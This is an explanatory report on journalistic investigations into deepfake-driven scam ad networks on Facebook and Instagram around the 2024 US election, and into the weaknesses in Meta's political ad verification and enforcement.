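# ProPublica's reporting on AI deepfake scam ads on Facebook and Instagram

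## Political ads on Facebook and the reporting before October 2024

In October 2024, Craig Silverman of ProPublica and Priyanjana Bengani of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism published *Exploiting Meta's Weaknesses, Deceptive Political Ads Thrived on Facebook and Instagram in Run-Up to Election*. Their investigation covered eight advertising networks on Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns. The networks advertised government money that did not exist, insurance under false pretences and Donald Trump merchandise with hidden subscriptions. Some of the ads contained deepfakes, which are audio or video made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not.

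ProPublica is a US non-profit investigative newsroom, and the Tow Center is part of Columbia University's journalism school. They pooled data with the Tech Transparency Project (TTP), a non-profit that researches large technology platforms. TTP published its own report, *Broken Promises*, the same month.

Silverman had followed this kind of fraud for years. He worked at ProPublica from 2021 to 2025, and before that he was media editor of BuzzFeed News and a fellow at the Tow Center. In BuzzFeed News' *We Found The Company Behind Scammy Facebook Ads Featuring Marilyn Denis*, he described the business of Ads Inc., a San Diego marketing agency that had placed more than $50 million worth of ads on Facebook. The ads used celebrities' images without permission to offer a "free trial" of a product. Customers thought they were paying a small shipping fee, and later discovered an expensive monthly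 subscription. Facebook sent the agency a cease-and-desist letter in autumn 2019, and Ads Inc. laid off its staff and closed. BuzzFeed News' *Ads Inc. Shut Down, But The Tools It Used To Trick People* recounts that Facebook still could not keep the remnants of the company off its platform.

### How an ad reaches a user, and what a click is worth

Every ad on Facebook runs under a page, the public profile of a business, organisation or well-known person. A separate ad account pays for the ad. One page can have several linked ad accounts, so closing one does not necessarily stop the page from advertising.

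According to Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards*, Meta uses automated review to check ads against its standards, with manual checks "in some instances". An ad that passes competes in an automated auction whenever a space opens in somebody's feed. The result depends on the advertiser's bid and on Meta's prediction of how that user will respond. Each showing of an ad counts as one impression, even if the same person sees it five times, so impression totals don't show how many people saw the ad.

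A scam ad is a paid advertisement that deceives people to take their money or personal information. Some scam ads lead to a checkout page. Many others lead only to a form that asks for a name, a phone number and perhaps an age or income, and the ad's operator sells the completed form to a company that wants customers. This is called lead generation, and it is an ordinary business when the advertising is honest. In the October 2024 investigation, telemarketers bought the forms and could use them for legitimate offers or further scams.

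The operator's profit on each completed form is the price a buyer pays for it minus the cost of the advertising. Suppose, with invented figures, that the ads cost $8 per form and a call centre pays $12. The operator earns $4 per form whether or not the promised benefit exists. If a false promise of free money doubles the share of viewers who fill in the form, the advertising cost per form falls to $4 and the profit per form doubles to $8.

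A single company can also use both lead generation and the subscription trap. *Fraud Factory*, an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), described fake celebrity endorsements that collected contact details for dubious investment brokers. Ads Inc. had made large profits from thousands of ads for fake cryptocurrency platforms of this sort.

### Meta's rules for political ads

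Meta created its special rules for political advertising in response to Russian ads on Facebook. Between 2015 and 2017 the Internet Research Agency, an organisation in Saint Petersburg, spent about $100,000 on more than 3,000 Facebook ads, according to the design firm Fathom. The ads that Facebook identified as Russian did not state who had paid for them. One set promoted a Black Lives Matter rally under the name "Blacktivist".

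Facebook's new system for political ads started in the United States on 24 May 2018. Rob Leathern (2018), its director of product management, announced in *Shining a Light on Ads With Political Content* that every ad about elections or political issues would need a "paid for by" disclaimer, meant to name the person or organisation behind the ad. Buyers would have to verify their identity and location. The ads would also stay in a public archive, now called the Ad Library, for seven years. Fortune (2018) reported that this period was intended to cover a US senator's six-year term.

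Meta's category of ads about social issues, elections or politics is broader than campaign advertising. It includes subjects such as health care and immigration, so an ad for a health insurance subsidy can qualify even if it has nothing to do with an election.

In the United States, the Ad Library shows ordinary ads only while they are running. It keeps election and social issues ads after they stop, with ranges for each ad's spending and impressions. A researcher can therefore reconstruct years of activity by a scammer who used the political category, but not by one who avoided it. The oldest election and social issues ads began to leave the library on 24 May 2025.

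On the day the archive opened, ProPublica reporters found political ads missing from it, one of them within minutes of Facebook's announcement. They also objected that Facebook disclosed the age, gender and location of the people who saw an ad, but not the audience the advertiser had chosen to target. A later audit at New York University covered May 2018 to June 2019. More than half of the pages that showed US political ads in that period concealed who was behind them, according to Political Wire's *Stealth Political Ads Flood Facebook* (2020).

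Facebook acknowledged part of the problem. Advertisers had tried to use misleading disclaimers, wrote Harbath and Schiff (2019), in *Updates to Ads About Social Issues, Elections or Politics in the US*, and the company would now ask for more information about the organisation as well as the individual's identity document. An advertiser could qualify as a "Confirmed Organization" with one of three credentials:

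- a tax registration number, known as an Employer Identification Number
- a government or military website with a matching email address
- a registration number from the Federal Election Commission

Smaller groups and local politicians often have none of these, and Facebook allowed them two other options. They could supply a verifiable phone number, a business email, a postal address and a matching website, or they could give no organisational details and rely on the legal name of the page's administrator. The Associated Press report *Facebook Tightens Political Ad Rules* (Ortutay, 2019) pointed to loopholes on the day of the announcement.

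Meta later relaxed the requirement further by letting advertisers show the name of their Facebook page as the entity that had paid. Google, its main US competitor for election ads, does not offer this option. Meta's guidelines still required the disclaimer to accurately name whoever was responsible. But operators choose their own page names, so the disclaimer on ads from a page called, for example, "Benefits Today" might name only "Benefits Today" as the payer.

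The check on the individual was more demanding, at least on paper. According to *Inauthentic Influencers* (2024), from Syracuse University's Institute for Democracy, Journalism & Citizenship, applicants had to provide photographs of both sides of a government identity document and a mailing address in the country where the ads would run. They also had to answer questions correctly from a credit-checking organisation about, for example, a former employer. Meta therefore learns who has applied for permission, but the public learns only what the disclaimer shows. The check is also of little use if the person who passed it then hands the account to somebody else.

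The rule on AI came last, in November 2023, when Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg (2023), announced in *How Meta Is Planning for Elections in 2024* that political and social issues advertisers would have to disclose certain digital alterations from the new year. It covers photorealistic images or video, and realistic-sounding audio, that depict a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. It also covers invented people and events. FedScoop's *Meta unveils new rules for AI-generated content in political ads* reported that minor edits that do not affect the ad's claim are exempt, and that Meta said it would reject ads without the required disclosure and might penalise the advertiser.

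This arrangement suits campaigns that want to follow the rules. A scammer who clones a president's voice to promote a non-existent payment has no reason to declare that the voice is fake, so Meta has to detect the ad itself.

It is unclear how many people Meta had reviewing political ads. The company laid off more than 20,000 employees in 2022 and 2023, including members of the integrity team that enforces its standards. Over the same period it cited a global safety and security workforce of around 40,000, and it told ProPublica that the number had grown since 2020. Ahead of the 2024 European Parliament elections, Meta (2024) said this workforce included 15,000 content reviewers, working in more than 80 languages across Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Neither number is a count of people who review political ads. Meta declined to say whether it had more staff on that work than at the previous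 presidential election, so the layoffs and workforce figures do not establish whether it cut ad review.

### Warnings from 2017 to 2024

ProPublica had come across political scam ads seven years earlier, before the Ad Library existed. In the autumn of 2017 it released the Political Ad Collector, a browser extension that let volunteers send in the political ads Facebook showed them. More than 16,000 people eventually took part, according to ProPublica. Jennifer Valentino-DeVries, Jeff Larson and Julia Angwin found that 14 of the first 8,000 or so ads hid consumer frauds, and described them in ProPublica's *Facebook Allowed Political Ads That Were Actually Scams and Malware* (2017).

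One of the 14 promised news of Trump's approval ratings and targeted users over 40 whom Facebook had labelled "very liberal". Some who clicked had their computers freeze and display a phone number to call for help. Restarting the computer would have fixed the problem, but people who called would have had to pay. Another group of ads claimed that the presidential adviser Kellyanne Conway was leaving the White House. In some browsers, the linked article said she had left to sell a skin cream, whose free trial led to automatic charges of nearly $100.

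Almost all of these advertisers used cloaking, which shows a harmless page to suspected scanners and sends ordinary users to the scam. The disguises were weak. One decoy site offered "10 Fantastic and Bizarre Caterpillar Facts", and the reporters argued that such pages themselves broke Facebook's rules on low-quality content. Snopes, a fact-checking site and Facebook partner, had warned about the Conway scheme months before.

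Fourteen ads out of more than 8,000 is fewer than two in a thousand, and the sample came from volunteers, so it is weak evidence of how common such scams were. Facebook had removed 12 of the 14 before ProPublica contacted it. The article does document how the scams worked. They used political feeling as bait, targeted people by age and outlook, and made a free offer with a hidden charge. The bait in 2017 was a written headline, but by 2024 a scammer could also imitate a politician's voice to deliver the sales pitch.

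In March 2024, the Forbes reporter Emily Baker-White (2024) described examples of such ads in *Deepfaked Celebrities Hawked A Massive Trump Scam On Facebook And YouTube*. In one, a deepfake of Martin Luther King Jr. praised Trump for more than two minutes, then another voice asked viewers to take a poll and claim a free Trump flag. Other ads used deepfakes of Trump and broadcaster Tucker Carlson. Customers who entered a card number for shipping incurred a recurring $80 charge disclosed only in the very fine print. Baker-White found no evidence that the Trump campaign was connected to the scheme.

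The ads had been viewed more than 100 million times on Facebook. One page had spent $1.5 million in four months, making it the fifth-largest political spender on Meta's platforms in that election cycle. The accounts behind the ads had also run hundreds of non-political ads that used cloned voices of Taylor Swift, Joe Rogan and others to promise $6,400 in government subsidies.

Baker-White's account of who placed the ads is perhaps the most useful part of the article because it shows the limits of identity checks. Dan Wang, a marketer whose accounts had carried the ads, told her that he had not posted the deepfakes. He said that nearly 100 clients, some in India and Singapore, paid him a percentage of their ad spending for direct access to his ad accounts, and that he relied on the platforms' review systems to catch violations. Meta forbids renting accounts and buying US political ads from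 abroad, but when an account is rented out, verifying its owner does not identify who made the ad.

The money passed through similar intermediaries. A company called Vertical Merchants offered people up to $1,000 a month to let it open a business and a bank account in their names. Banks penalise a merchant when too many customers dispute their charges, and spreading the payments over many small companies keeps each one below the threshold. Vertical Merchants did not respond to Forbes. After Baker-White's inquiries, Meta took down the accounts, referred the matter to law enforcement and issued a cease-and-desist letter.

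The problem extended beyond American politics. In June 2024, ahead of elections in Europe, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Facebook failed to block thousands of political ads peddling false information* (2024) described more than 8,000 misleading ads, some with AI-manipulated videos of politicians. Most of the ads promoted an investment scam.

A month later the Syracuse researchers published a systematic count for the United States, in the second report of a yearlong project on the 2024 elections. They collected Facebook and Instagram ads that mentioned a presidential primary candidate by name between 1 September 2023 and 30 April 2024. Excluding the candidates' own advertising, they counted 2,203 groups that had spent an estimated $18.7 million on ads that received more than a billion impressions. Meta gives only a spending range for each ad, so the researchers added up the midpoints.

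To find hidden connections, the team combined the Ad Library's data with contact details from the disclaimers and the Facebook pages. Software then linked pages that shared a phone number, email address, street address or website, which produced 158 networks. As a second test, the team looked for near-identical ad texts on pages that appeared independent.

The researchers recognized that a shared phone number is weak evidence by itself. Most of the 158 networks looked legitimate. One linked the pages of California congressman Adam Schiff to a political committee of Michigan governor Gretchen Whitmer, probably because both used the same consultant. The researchers became suspicious when pages with different names and supposed sponsors used the same contact details and wording, and posted almost nothing except ads.

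The largest network of that kind, which the researchers named after a page called Liberty Defender Group, had spent about $1.5 million. It ran ads for Trump flags, hats and coins, and also for dubious health benefits. Facebook removed the Liberty Defender Group page in early March 2024 for breaking its policy on scams, but another page in the network was still running the same promotion when the researchers wrote. Text matching also linked the network to a second group of 13 pages that shared none of its contact details.

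Deepfakes were a small part of what the Institute for Democracy, Journalism & Citizenship found. The researchers identified cloned voices of Trump and Carlson on only a few pages, and thought Facebook might have missed the Carlson ones. They may have undercounted deepfakes, since their text comparison did not cover what speakers said in the videos. They also searched only for ads that named a candidate, so they would have missed a subsidy ad that named nobody.

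One page in the Liberty Defender network used the name and likeness of a nationally known television meteorologist. The same page appeared in the October investigation as part of the largest of the eight networks. The Tech Transparency Project noted that Forbes had already identified some of the network's pages, and ProPublica reported that Meta had not acted against the network as a whole after either publication.

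## October 2024: eight advertising networks and what their ads did

In December 2023, video ads began running on the Facebook page of Adam Klotz, a Fox News meteorologist. In some, an AI imitation of Donald Trump's voice offered "$6,400 with your name on it, no payback required". In others, an imitation of Joe Biden made the same offer. No such payment existed. Klotz told ProPublica through a spokesperson that his page had been hacked and he was locked out. He learned of the ads only when ProPublica's reporters contacted him in late August 2024, and by then the page had run more than 300 of them.

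The Tech Transparency Project's report *Meta Hosts Sprawling Pro-Trump Scam Ad Network as Election Nears*, also titled *Broken Promises*, describes one of these ads, which ran on Facebook and Instagram on 11 and 12 December 2023. The video flashed the words "Live: New Stimulus Program Update" and showed Trump speaking. An imitation of his voice told viewers who were "feeling a pinch with the bills" about a $6,400 payment, part of a "hush-hush year-end incentive by the state". People who clicked on the $6,400 ads reached a form that asked for their personal information, and telemarketers bought the completed forms.

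TTP judged the voice fake because it did not match the movements of Trump's mouth. The mismatch is good evidence that the audio doesn't belong to the footage, but dubbing in a human impressionist would also cause it. ProPublica states outright that AI generated the audio, although its methodology describes no forensic test.

The "paid for by" disclaimer on the ads named a "Klotz Policy Group", which has no connection with Klotz. ProPublica could not find it in OpenCorporates or other databases of registered businesses. After the reporters' email, Fox News asked Meta to remove the ads and give Klotz his page back. The page kept advertising easy money until early October, about ten months after the first ads, and spent a total of $38,246 in that time. Klotz still had no access to the page when the investigation was published at the end of October.

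### How the reporters connected the pages

ProPublica and the Tow Center started by searching the Ad Library for keywords such as "benefits", "subsidy", "stimulus", "$6400" and "burial", which they took from earlier reports, lawsuits and investigations by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Before adding a page to their list, they looked at its ads, disclaimers, other content and the information about its managers.

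The reporters then used the confirmed pages to find more. They searched the library for keywords taken from the ads and for the websites the ads linked to. They used the Ad Library Report, a companion tool, to find all of each advertiser's pages. They also looked for other pages with the same details in their disclaimers. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) recommends much the same process for any subject, in which reporters collect relevant ads, use the ads' accounts and linked websites to find other ads, and repeat.

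This is a good way to find networks, but it would have missed any that used none of the search terms and shared nothing with the pages already on the list. The results therefore don't measure how common such networks are or what share of Meta's political ads were scams.

The Klotz page belonged to the largest network, which the reporters called Patriot Democracy because many of its ad accounts used that name. They linked its pages through three web domains in the disclaimers, named Patriot Democracy, Tactical Empowerment and Informed Empowerment. The address in Klotz's disclaimer was the Patriot Democracy domain with "klotzpolicygroup" added at the end, and it opened a page promoting dental coverage for people on Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for Americans aged 65 and over. Tech Transparency Project researchers found that disclaimers throughout the network led to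 this same page on one of the three domains, and from there to the same privacy policy. Many disclaimers also repeated phone numbers and street addresses. The reporters checked the Domain Name System, which translates domain names into computer addresses, and found all three domains on one server.

The repeated page and contact details are much stronger evidence than the shared server, which would be weak by itself because hosting companies put many unrelated websites on one machine. Researchers at Syracuse University's Institute for Democracy, Journalism & Citizenship had also found the meteorologist's page by another route a few months earlier. That page shared a street address and a phone number with a page in the name of "Jordan Michaels", which had email addresses and a website in common with pages for health benefits and Trump merchandise.

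All this makes it very likely that the pages got their disclaimers from a common source, but it does not establish that one company made all the ads. So many pages could also have used the same details because a marketer let many clients advertise through his accounts, as Dan Wang told Forbes he did.

TTP investigated only this network. It exchanged analyses with ProPublica and the Tow Center, but produced its report independently and showed it to ProPublica before publication. Both investigations found 232 pages, more than 110,000 ads and over $13 million in spending. Because the organisations pooled their data, the matching figures do not independently confirm each other. The other seven networks appear only in the investigation by ProPublica and the Tow Center.

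### The size of the eight networks

Together, the networks controlled more than 340 Facebook pages and associated Instagram and Messenger accounts. They placed more than 160,000 election and social issues ads in English and Spanish, and Meta showed these ads nearly 900 million times. The networks spent just over $25 million. A single advertiser with that total would have ranked 11th in spending on such ads since Meta began sharing data in 2018. The sum was about 0.02% of the more than $115 billion Meta earned from advertising each year.

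These totals cover all the networks' election and social issues ads, whether or not they contained a deepfake. The reporters vetted pages, then downloaded every such ad those pages had run. Some ads were a photograph with text, and others used genuine footage. For hijacked pages, the downloads would also have included any political ads the real owner had placed before losing control. Neither investigation published a count of deepfakes. TTP wrote only that "many" ads in the Patriot Democracy network used fake audio of Trump or Biden.

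Dividing $25 million by 900 million impressions gives a cost of about $28 per thousand impressions. The true cost was probably lower, because ProPublica counted only the lowest figure in the Ad Library's range for each ad. An ad with a range of 10,000 to 15,000 would add 10,000 to the total even if Meta had shown it 14,000 times. ProPublica estimated that the ads "likely had tens of thousands more impressions", which seems much too low, since an average of 100 uncounted impressions per ad would add 16 million. The spending figures do not have this problem, because the Ad Library gives a total for each page.

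At $28 per thousand impressions, an operator who sold each completed form for a hypothetical $12 would break even with two or three forms per thousand, so the ads could make money even if almost everyone ignored them.

### Patriot Democracy

Patriot Democracy accounted for about two-thirds of the ads and half of the spending. Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2024), a press release from the watchdog group that runs TTP, puts the spending at $13.3 million since August 2020. Some of the ads were still running in October 2024.

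Many of the network's pages had names that sounded like public programmes, such as "USA Stimulus Fund", "US Financial Relief" and "Government Cash Program". Meta also let their owners choose false labels, so a user who checked a page before clicking would have found apparent confirmation that the offer was official. Government Cash Program was labelled a "Government Website" and US Financial Relief a "Government organization". More than 20 other pages were labelled a "Public Service".

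Hijacked pages offered a different kind of credibility, because they came with a real person's name and a blue verification badge. Besides Klotz, TTP identified three people who had lost their pages:

- Jim Heath, a journalist in Arizona, whose page advertised a "2024 Emergency Loan Plan" over video of Trump rallies. He wrote to Facebook daily without receiving a response, and later regained control.
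- Allisyn Snyder, an actress and producer, who lost her page during a podcast interview in November 2023 when somebody asked her to change a setting on her account.
- A local television anchor, who asked TTP not to name him. Somebody hacked his page in March 2023, and it later carried more than $45,000 worth of scam ads.

Dozens of pages in the network listed managers in countries outside the United States, including Vietnam, the Philippines, Bangladesh, India, Colombia and Israel. Meta's identity check for American political ads requires a US document and address, so these managers should not have qualified on their own. TTP had previously documented a black market on Facebook for pages that already had authorisation, but could not determine whether the managers had bought such pages or obtained approval directly from Meta.

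The evidence suggests that the operators wanted money more than political influence, although TTP also argued that foreign managers on pages praising Trump raised questions about election interference. The Klotz page used both Trump's and Biden's voices to make the same offer. The Syracuse researchers noticed a similar pattern in the part of the network they studied, where benefit offers tended to come from pages with progressive messages and merchandise offers from conservative ones. Appealing to both sides makes sense for an operator who wants customers from both parties, but one trying to help a single candidate would have little reason to do it.

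The reporters could not find the network's owner. The addresses in the disclaimers often belonged to WeWork co-working spaces or UPS stores. The phone numbers led to generic voicemails, except for one, where a man answered and said he had never run ads on Meta and did not know why his number was there. He couldn't talk for long because he was heading to court, and suggested speaking later. He did not pick up the next call, and the number soon stopped working. The domain registration records were private, and Meta did not answer specific questions about the network. The page managers' locations don't identify the owner either, since a manager could be an employee, a contractor or the buyer of a stolen page.

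### Free cash and health subsidies

More than 30,000 ads across the eight networks falsely claimed that nearly all Americans could receive government subsidies, or offered a "FREE Health Insurance Program". Meta showed them at least 38 million times. They made up almost a fifth of the networks' ads but only about 4% of the impressions.

In July 2024, a page called "Your Great America" advertised a $1,400 "health credit" to people who earned less than $60,000 a year. The link opened a website where a chatbot, "Emily from Health Benefits", asked some questions and then told the user to phone for more information. The site had a small-print disclaimer at the bottom that it was not affiliated with the Affordable Care Act (ACA), the 2010 law that lets Americans buy subsidised private health insurance through public marketplaces.

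Another page, "Business Tax Secrets", ran Spanish-language ads offering $6,400 for everyday expenses such as food, gas or rent. The ads linked to a health insurance survey. Whatever people answered, the site told them they had "prequalified" and urged them to call before the deadline. The page ran more than 2,200 political ads and spent over $184,000.

People who called could lose their health cover. KFF Health News' *Misleading Ads Play Key Role in Schemes to Gin Up Unauthorized ACA* described the process, based on a class action filed in Florida in April 2024 and interviews with the lawyers behind it. Callers reached an insurance call centre, which paid the company behind the ad for transferring the call. An agent needed only a person's name, date of birth and state to enrol them in a plan, or switch their existing one, through private websites connected to the federal marketplace. The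 insurer then paid the agent a monthly commission.

Because of how the ACA's tax credits work, victims might not notice, and some later received tax bills. The size of a credit depends on household income, and the government can pay it in advance, directly to the insurer. If an agent reports a low enough income, the credit may cover the whole premium, so the customer pays nothing each month. But when the customer files a tax return, the government compares the advance payments with their actual income and can demand repayment. Other victims discovered that they had lost their previous insurance, or that their new plan did not include their doctor.

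Angelina Wells, a plaintiff from Texas, responded to a Facebook ad for a $6,400 cash card in November 2023. According to the lawsuit, she never received the card, and by January call centre agents had switched her at least three times, to three different insurers, without her consent. KFF Health News does not connect the ad to any of the eight networks, so her case illustrates the scheme but is not evidence of what their pages did.

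KFF Health News' *Lawsuit Alleges Obamacare Plan-Switching Scheme Targeted Low-Income Consumers* reported that the lawsuit also alleged two call centres spent tens of thousands of dollars a day on the names of people who had answered such ads. The companies denied wrongdoing. The docket in Georgetown Law's *Conswallo Turner et al v Enhance Health LLC et al* lists a settlement notice in April 2025 and dismissals of the call centre companies in May, but no verdict, so the allegations against them remain unproven.

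Between January and August 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS, 2024), which runs the federal marketplace, received 183,553 complaints from people enrolled without their consent and another 90,863 about plan switches. From 19 July, the agency blocked agents from changing a customer's enrolment unless the agent was already associated with it or the customer joined a three-way call. Complaints about unauthorised changes then fell by about 30%.

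It is unclear how much of this harm began with an ad on Facebook, because the official figures do not record how an agent found each victim. Insurance marketers told ProPublica that Facebook ads were scammers' preferred method, and Jason Doss, one of the lawyers in the Florida case, said the ads had "played a big part". But *Health Insurance Marketplaces* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that agents could look up a customer's full enrolment record with a name and date of birth, which are often publicly available. A dishonest agent could therefore switch the plan of someone who had never clicked on an ad. Confirmed complaints kept rising after 2024, reaching about 300,000 in 2025, more than four times the 2023 figure. Unauthorised switches fell sharply in 2025, but unauthorised enrolments rose by more than switches fell.

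### Trump merchandise

More than 13,000 ads used divisive political language or false claims to sell unofficial Trump merchandise. These ads usually did less harm than the insurance ads, but the harm was easier to trace. In September 2024, Sam Roberson, a 57-year-old Texan, saw an ad from a page called "Stars and Stripes Supply" for a coin that showed Trump raising his fist after the assassination attempt in Pennsylvania. He paid $39.99 for 11 coins, which he meant to give to his grandchildren. The coins arrived, but two weeks later the seller charged his card another $29.99 for a subscription he didn't know he had.

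When ProPublica called the seller's customer service line, a representative said that buyers who chose the "VIP" option at checkout got a discount and automatically joined a monthly membership. The representative said the site and an email told customers this, and hung up when asked how often people complained. Stars and Stripes Supply had spent more than $700,000 on Meta ads.

Other sellers advertised free gifts, typically a flag, hat or coin for Trump supporters who took a poll. The poll made the offer look like a political act. The Syracuse researchers followed the links and found four questions about Trump, then a form for contact details, then a request for a card number to cover shipping. On one site that TTP examined, the notice of a $79.97 monthly membership was in small print below the "complete my order" button.

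That site belonged to an ad with a deepfake of Eric Trump, Donald Trump's son. The ad ran in September 2024 on a page called "Frontier of Freedom" and included real clips from his speech at the Republican National Convention. Partway through, his mouth stopped matching the words, and the voice told viewers to take a poll and claim a gift. The real clips probably made the fake part harder to notice, because viewers had just heard his actual voice.

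The page "Truly American" ran an ad offering a free flag and coin. It showed a picture of Donald Trump with a bloodied ear while a woman's voice, presented as Melania Trump's, complained that "cancel-culture mobs" were silencing gay conservatives. ProPublica does not specify whether AI produced the voice.

Some of the deceptive ads did not imitate a real person. An October 2024 ad from "Patriot Pro Supply" showed what appeared to be an AI-generated newsreader warning that radical groups were campaigning to ban a Trump-Vance coin from online platforms. Another page, "Patriot Sanctuary", which spent more than $323,000 on ads, showed a real appearance by Barack Obama with crude anti-Biden chants added to the soundtrack.

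### What the evidence shows about older users

Several of the offers were for older people. The website behind Patriot Democracy's disclaimers promoted dental coverage for Medicare recipients. In August 2024, a page called "Chris Lee" advertised a "grocery spending card" worth $3,600 for senior citizens. Other networks sold burial insurance, and one ad said Illinois residents under 89 might qualify for up to $35,000 in funeral cover.

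Jeff Allen is a former Meta data scientist and the chief research officer of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit for people who work on platform safety. He also thought that older people were the main victims, and told ProPublica that if the operators had given Facebook more than $10 million, "they may have extracted $15 million from American seniors". He was illustrating why the advertising might be profitable and did not present this as a measurement.

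Neither ProPublica nor TTP published a breakdown of the ads' viewers by age in October 2024, although the Ad Library had the data for one. The Syracuse researchers found from this data that advertisers were more likely to target older Americans than younger ones, but their figures covered all 2,203 groups in their study, most of them legitimate. Campaigns have a reason unrelated to scams to favour older people, who vote more often.

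## How the ads passed Meta's review, and who acted against them

Before the reporters contacted Meta, it had acted against roughly 140 of the more than 340 pages in the eight networks, or about 40%. In Patriot Democracy, the largest network, ProPublica found that Meta had stopped just over 7,000 of more than 110,000 ads for breaking its standards, or roughly 6%. Meta had shown those ads nearly 60 million times before stopping them.

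That is about 8,500 impressions per removed ad. The average across all ads in the eight networks was about 5,600, so Meta does not seem to have caught the removed ads early. But a few very widely shown ads could account for the difference, and ProPublica did not publish figures for individual ads.

The 6% understates what Meta did because it covers only ads that Meta removed individually. The reporters counted ads with the notice "This content was removed because it didn't follow our Advertising Standards", which Meta adds when it removes a particular ad. If Meta disabled the whole page instead, the text on the page's ads did not change, so the reporters' count missed them. On most of the ads from Adam Klotz's hijacked page, the Tech Transparency Project saw a different notice saying that an account or page "we later disabled" had run them.

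But closing a page doesn't protect people who have already seen its ads. The 6% is therefore a reasonable guide to how often Meta stopped a particular ad, but not to how many ads came from pages it eventually closed. It also doesn't measure the share of scam ads that Meta's review catches, because the archive doesn't include ads that Meta rejected before they ran.

Margarita Franklin, a Meta spokesperson, told ProPublica that the company's systems "had already detected and disabled a large portion of the Pages", and that it had since reviewed and acted against the rest. The portion already disabled was 40 per cent, which is arguably large. But ProPublica did not publish how long those pages had been advertising when Meta acted, so it is impossible to tell whether Meta usually took a week or a year to close one.

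### Identical ads and pages that stayed open

Meta's review sometimes treated copies of the same ad differently. In August and September 2024, Stars and Stripes Supply, the page that sold Sam Roberson his Trump coins, ran seven versions of an ad in which an apparently AI-generated newsreader promoted a Trump-Vance coin. According to the Tech Transparency Project, Meta removed three of them under its policy on "unacceptable business practices", which covers fraud and scams. It left the other four up, although its own systems had identified them as having the same content. On 7 October another page, Patriot Pro Supply, began running the ad.

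ProPublica found that Meta consistently missed copies of ads it had already banned. Franklin replied that the company uses several automated methods to find duplicates, and trains its systems to recognise images and videos from removed ads so that they cannot run again. Scammers can make this harder by editing a video slightly each time. Such edits do not explain the coin ads, because the matching had worked on them and four of the seven were still not removed.

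Meta also failed to label the deepfakes that TTP examined. These included the imitation of Trump on Klotz's page, the altered speech by Eric Trump, and a May 2024 video on the page "USA Stimulus Fund" in which Joe Biden appeared to urge Americans to claim "free money". Meta's policy was that it "may" label manipulated media that has a particularly high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter, so it had some discretion.

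Meta could have rejected the ads that offered government money without working out whether AI had produced the voice. Its standards already banned ads that use deception to take people's money or personal information, and its rules for all content barred false offers of government funds. Fact-checkers had repeatedly debunked the $6,400 payment, and the news agency AFP had debunked "health credits" in March 2023. Meta could have searched its own archive for terms such as "$6400", as the reporters did, and the search would have worked whether an ad used a deepfake, a human impressionist or a photograph with text.

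In many cases Meta removed an ad but left the page and accounts behind it active, so the operator could try again. Some pages also ran material that Meta had already banned. In July 2024 a page called "USA Patriot" advertised an e-book about QAnon, a conspiracy theory that Meta had banned in 2020. One ad showed a man holding a giant letter Q in the colours of the American flag. The page spent more than $120,000 on over 250 political ads before it disappeared.

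The owners of hijacked pages had tried to alert Facebook. Allisyn Snyder, the actress who lost her page during a podcast interview, told TTP she never received a response. The local television anchor said Facebook was "absolutely zero help" and at first hostile. Someone in the Philippines still managed his page in October 2024, 19 months after the hack. A complaint from a page's real owner is much better evidence than an automated system usually has, but these owners' complaints did not get their pages back.

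### Payers that did not exist

The reporters found that more than 100,000 of the 160,000 ads did not accurately name who was responsible for them. Franklin told ProPublica that Meta has rules to prevent advertisers from abusing disclaimers that show only a page name. Such rules can't do much unless someone checks the name against a business register.

The easier of the two routes for organisations, which Harbath and Schiff announced in 2019, required only contact details and a matching website, which do not prove that an organisation exists. Patriot Democracy's disclaimers contained such details, and its operators could create a web address for another invented group by adding a new ending to a domain they already had, as they did with "klotzpolicygroup". The false names may have got through this way, but Meta did not answer specific questions about the network, so it is uncertain which route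 the network's pages used.

Google asks organisations for stronger proof. To verify one for US election ads, it accepts only a federal or state election registration number or an Employer Identification Number (EIN). In December 2021, Google (2021) announced that it would stop accepting a W-9, a tax form that a business fills in itself, as evidence of an EIN. Advertisers would instead need a document showing both the organisation's name and its EIN, such as a letter from the tax authorities, a certificate of incorporation or a recent bank statement.

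According to Google's *Apply for Election Ads verification*, the organisation behind an ad must verify itself even if an agency places the ad. For most formats, Google then writes the "Paid for by" label from the verified information, so an advertiser cannot pass the check under one name and type another into the label. An advertiser that changes its legal name must apply again.

"Klotz Policy Group" would have had difficulty meeting these requirements, since the reporters could find no such company. But a scammer can register a real company and obtain genuine documents for it. Investigators could then look up the name from Google's check, but users still wouldn't know whether the offer was honest. Google's check applies to election ads, while Meta's category also includes social issues, so Google might never check an ad for a health subsidy that mentioned no politician.

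Google has a separate check for health insurance ads. Ozoroski-Ghen (2021), in *A new certification for health insurance advertisers in the U.S.*, announced that from June 2021 Google would accept them only from government exchanges, insurers and licensed brokers. Advertisers would have to document that state law allowed them to sell health insurance, and private companies promoting Affordable Care Act plans would also have to prove they had registered with the federal government. Meta had no such requirement in October 2024 and did not respond to ProPublica's questions about health insurance advertisers.

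This difference matters because lead-generation companies ran most of the eight networks. Under Google's rule, a company that only collects names and sells them to call centres cannot advertise health insurance without a licence. But Google's *Healthcare and medicines* policy exempts ads exclusively for dental cover, which the website behind Patriot Democracy's disclaimers promoted. The policy's examples of restricted products are all health and medical cover, and do not include life or burial insurance.

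Google's rules were stricter, but it is unclear how much fraud they prevented. Neither ProPublica nor TTP counted scam ads on Google, and Forbes had found deepfakes from the Trump flag scheme on YouTube, which Google owns.

### Why the networks survived Meta's removals

Jeff Allen, the former Meta data scientist, blamed the structure of Meta's advertising system, which lets an operator connect one page to several ad accounts and user profiles. If Meta closes the page, the remaining accounts can pay for ads on a new one. To stop a network, Meta has to find all its pages, ad accounts and profiles and close them at about the same time. "These cracks have existed for the past eight years," Allen told ProPublica. He called Meta's enforcement "super spotty and inconsistent" and compared its strategy to Whac-A-Mole.

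Franklin said Meta does look for connections. It uses information about users, their payments and the devices they log in from to restrict or ban people who break its rules. These signals should work well against an operator who pays for 20 pages with the same credit card, but they are less useful when the account and card belong to somebody else.

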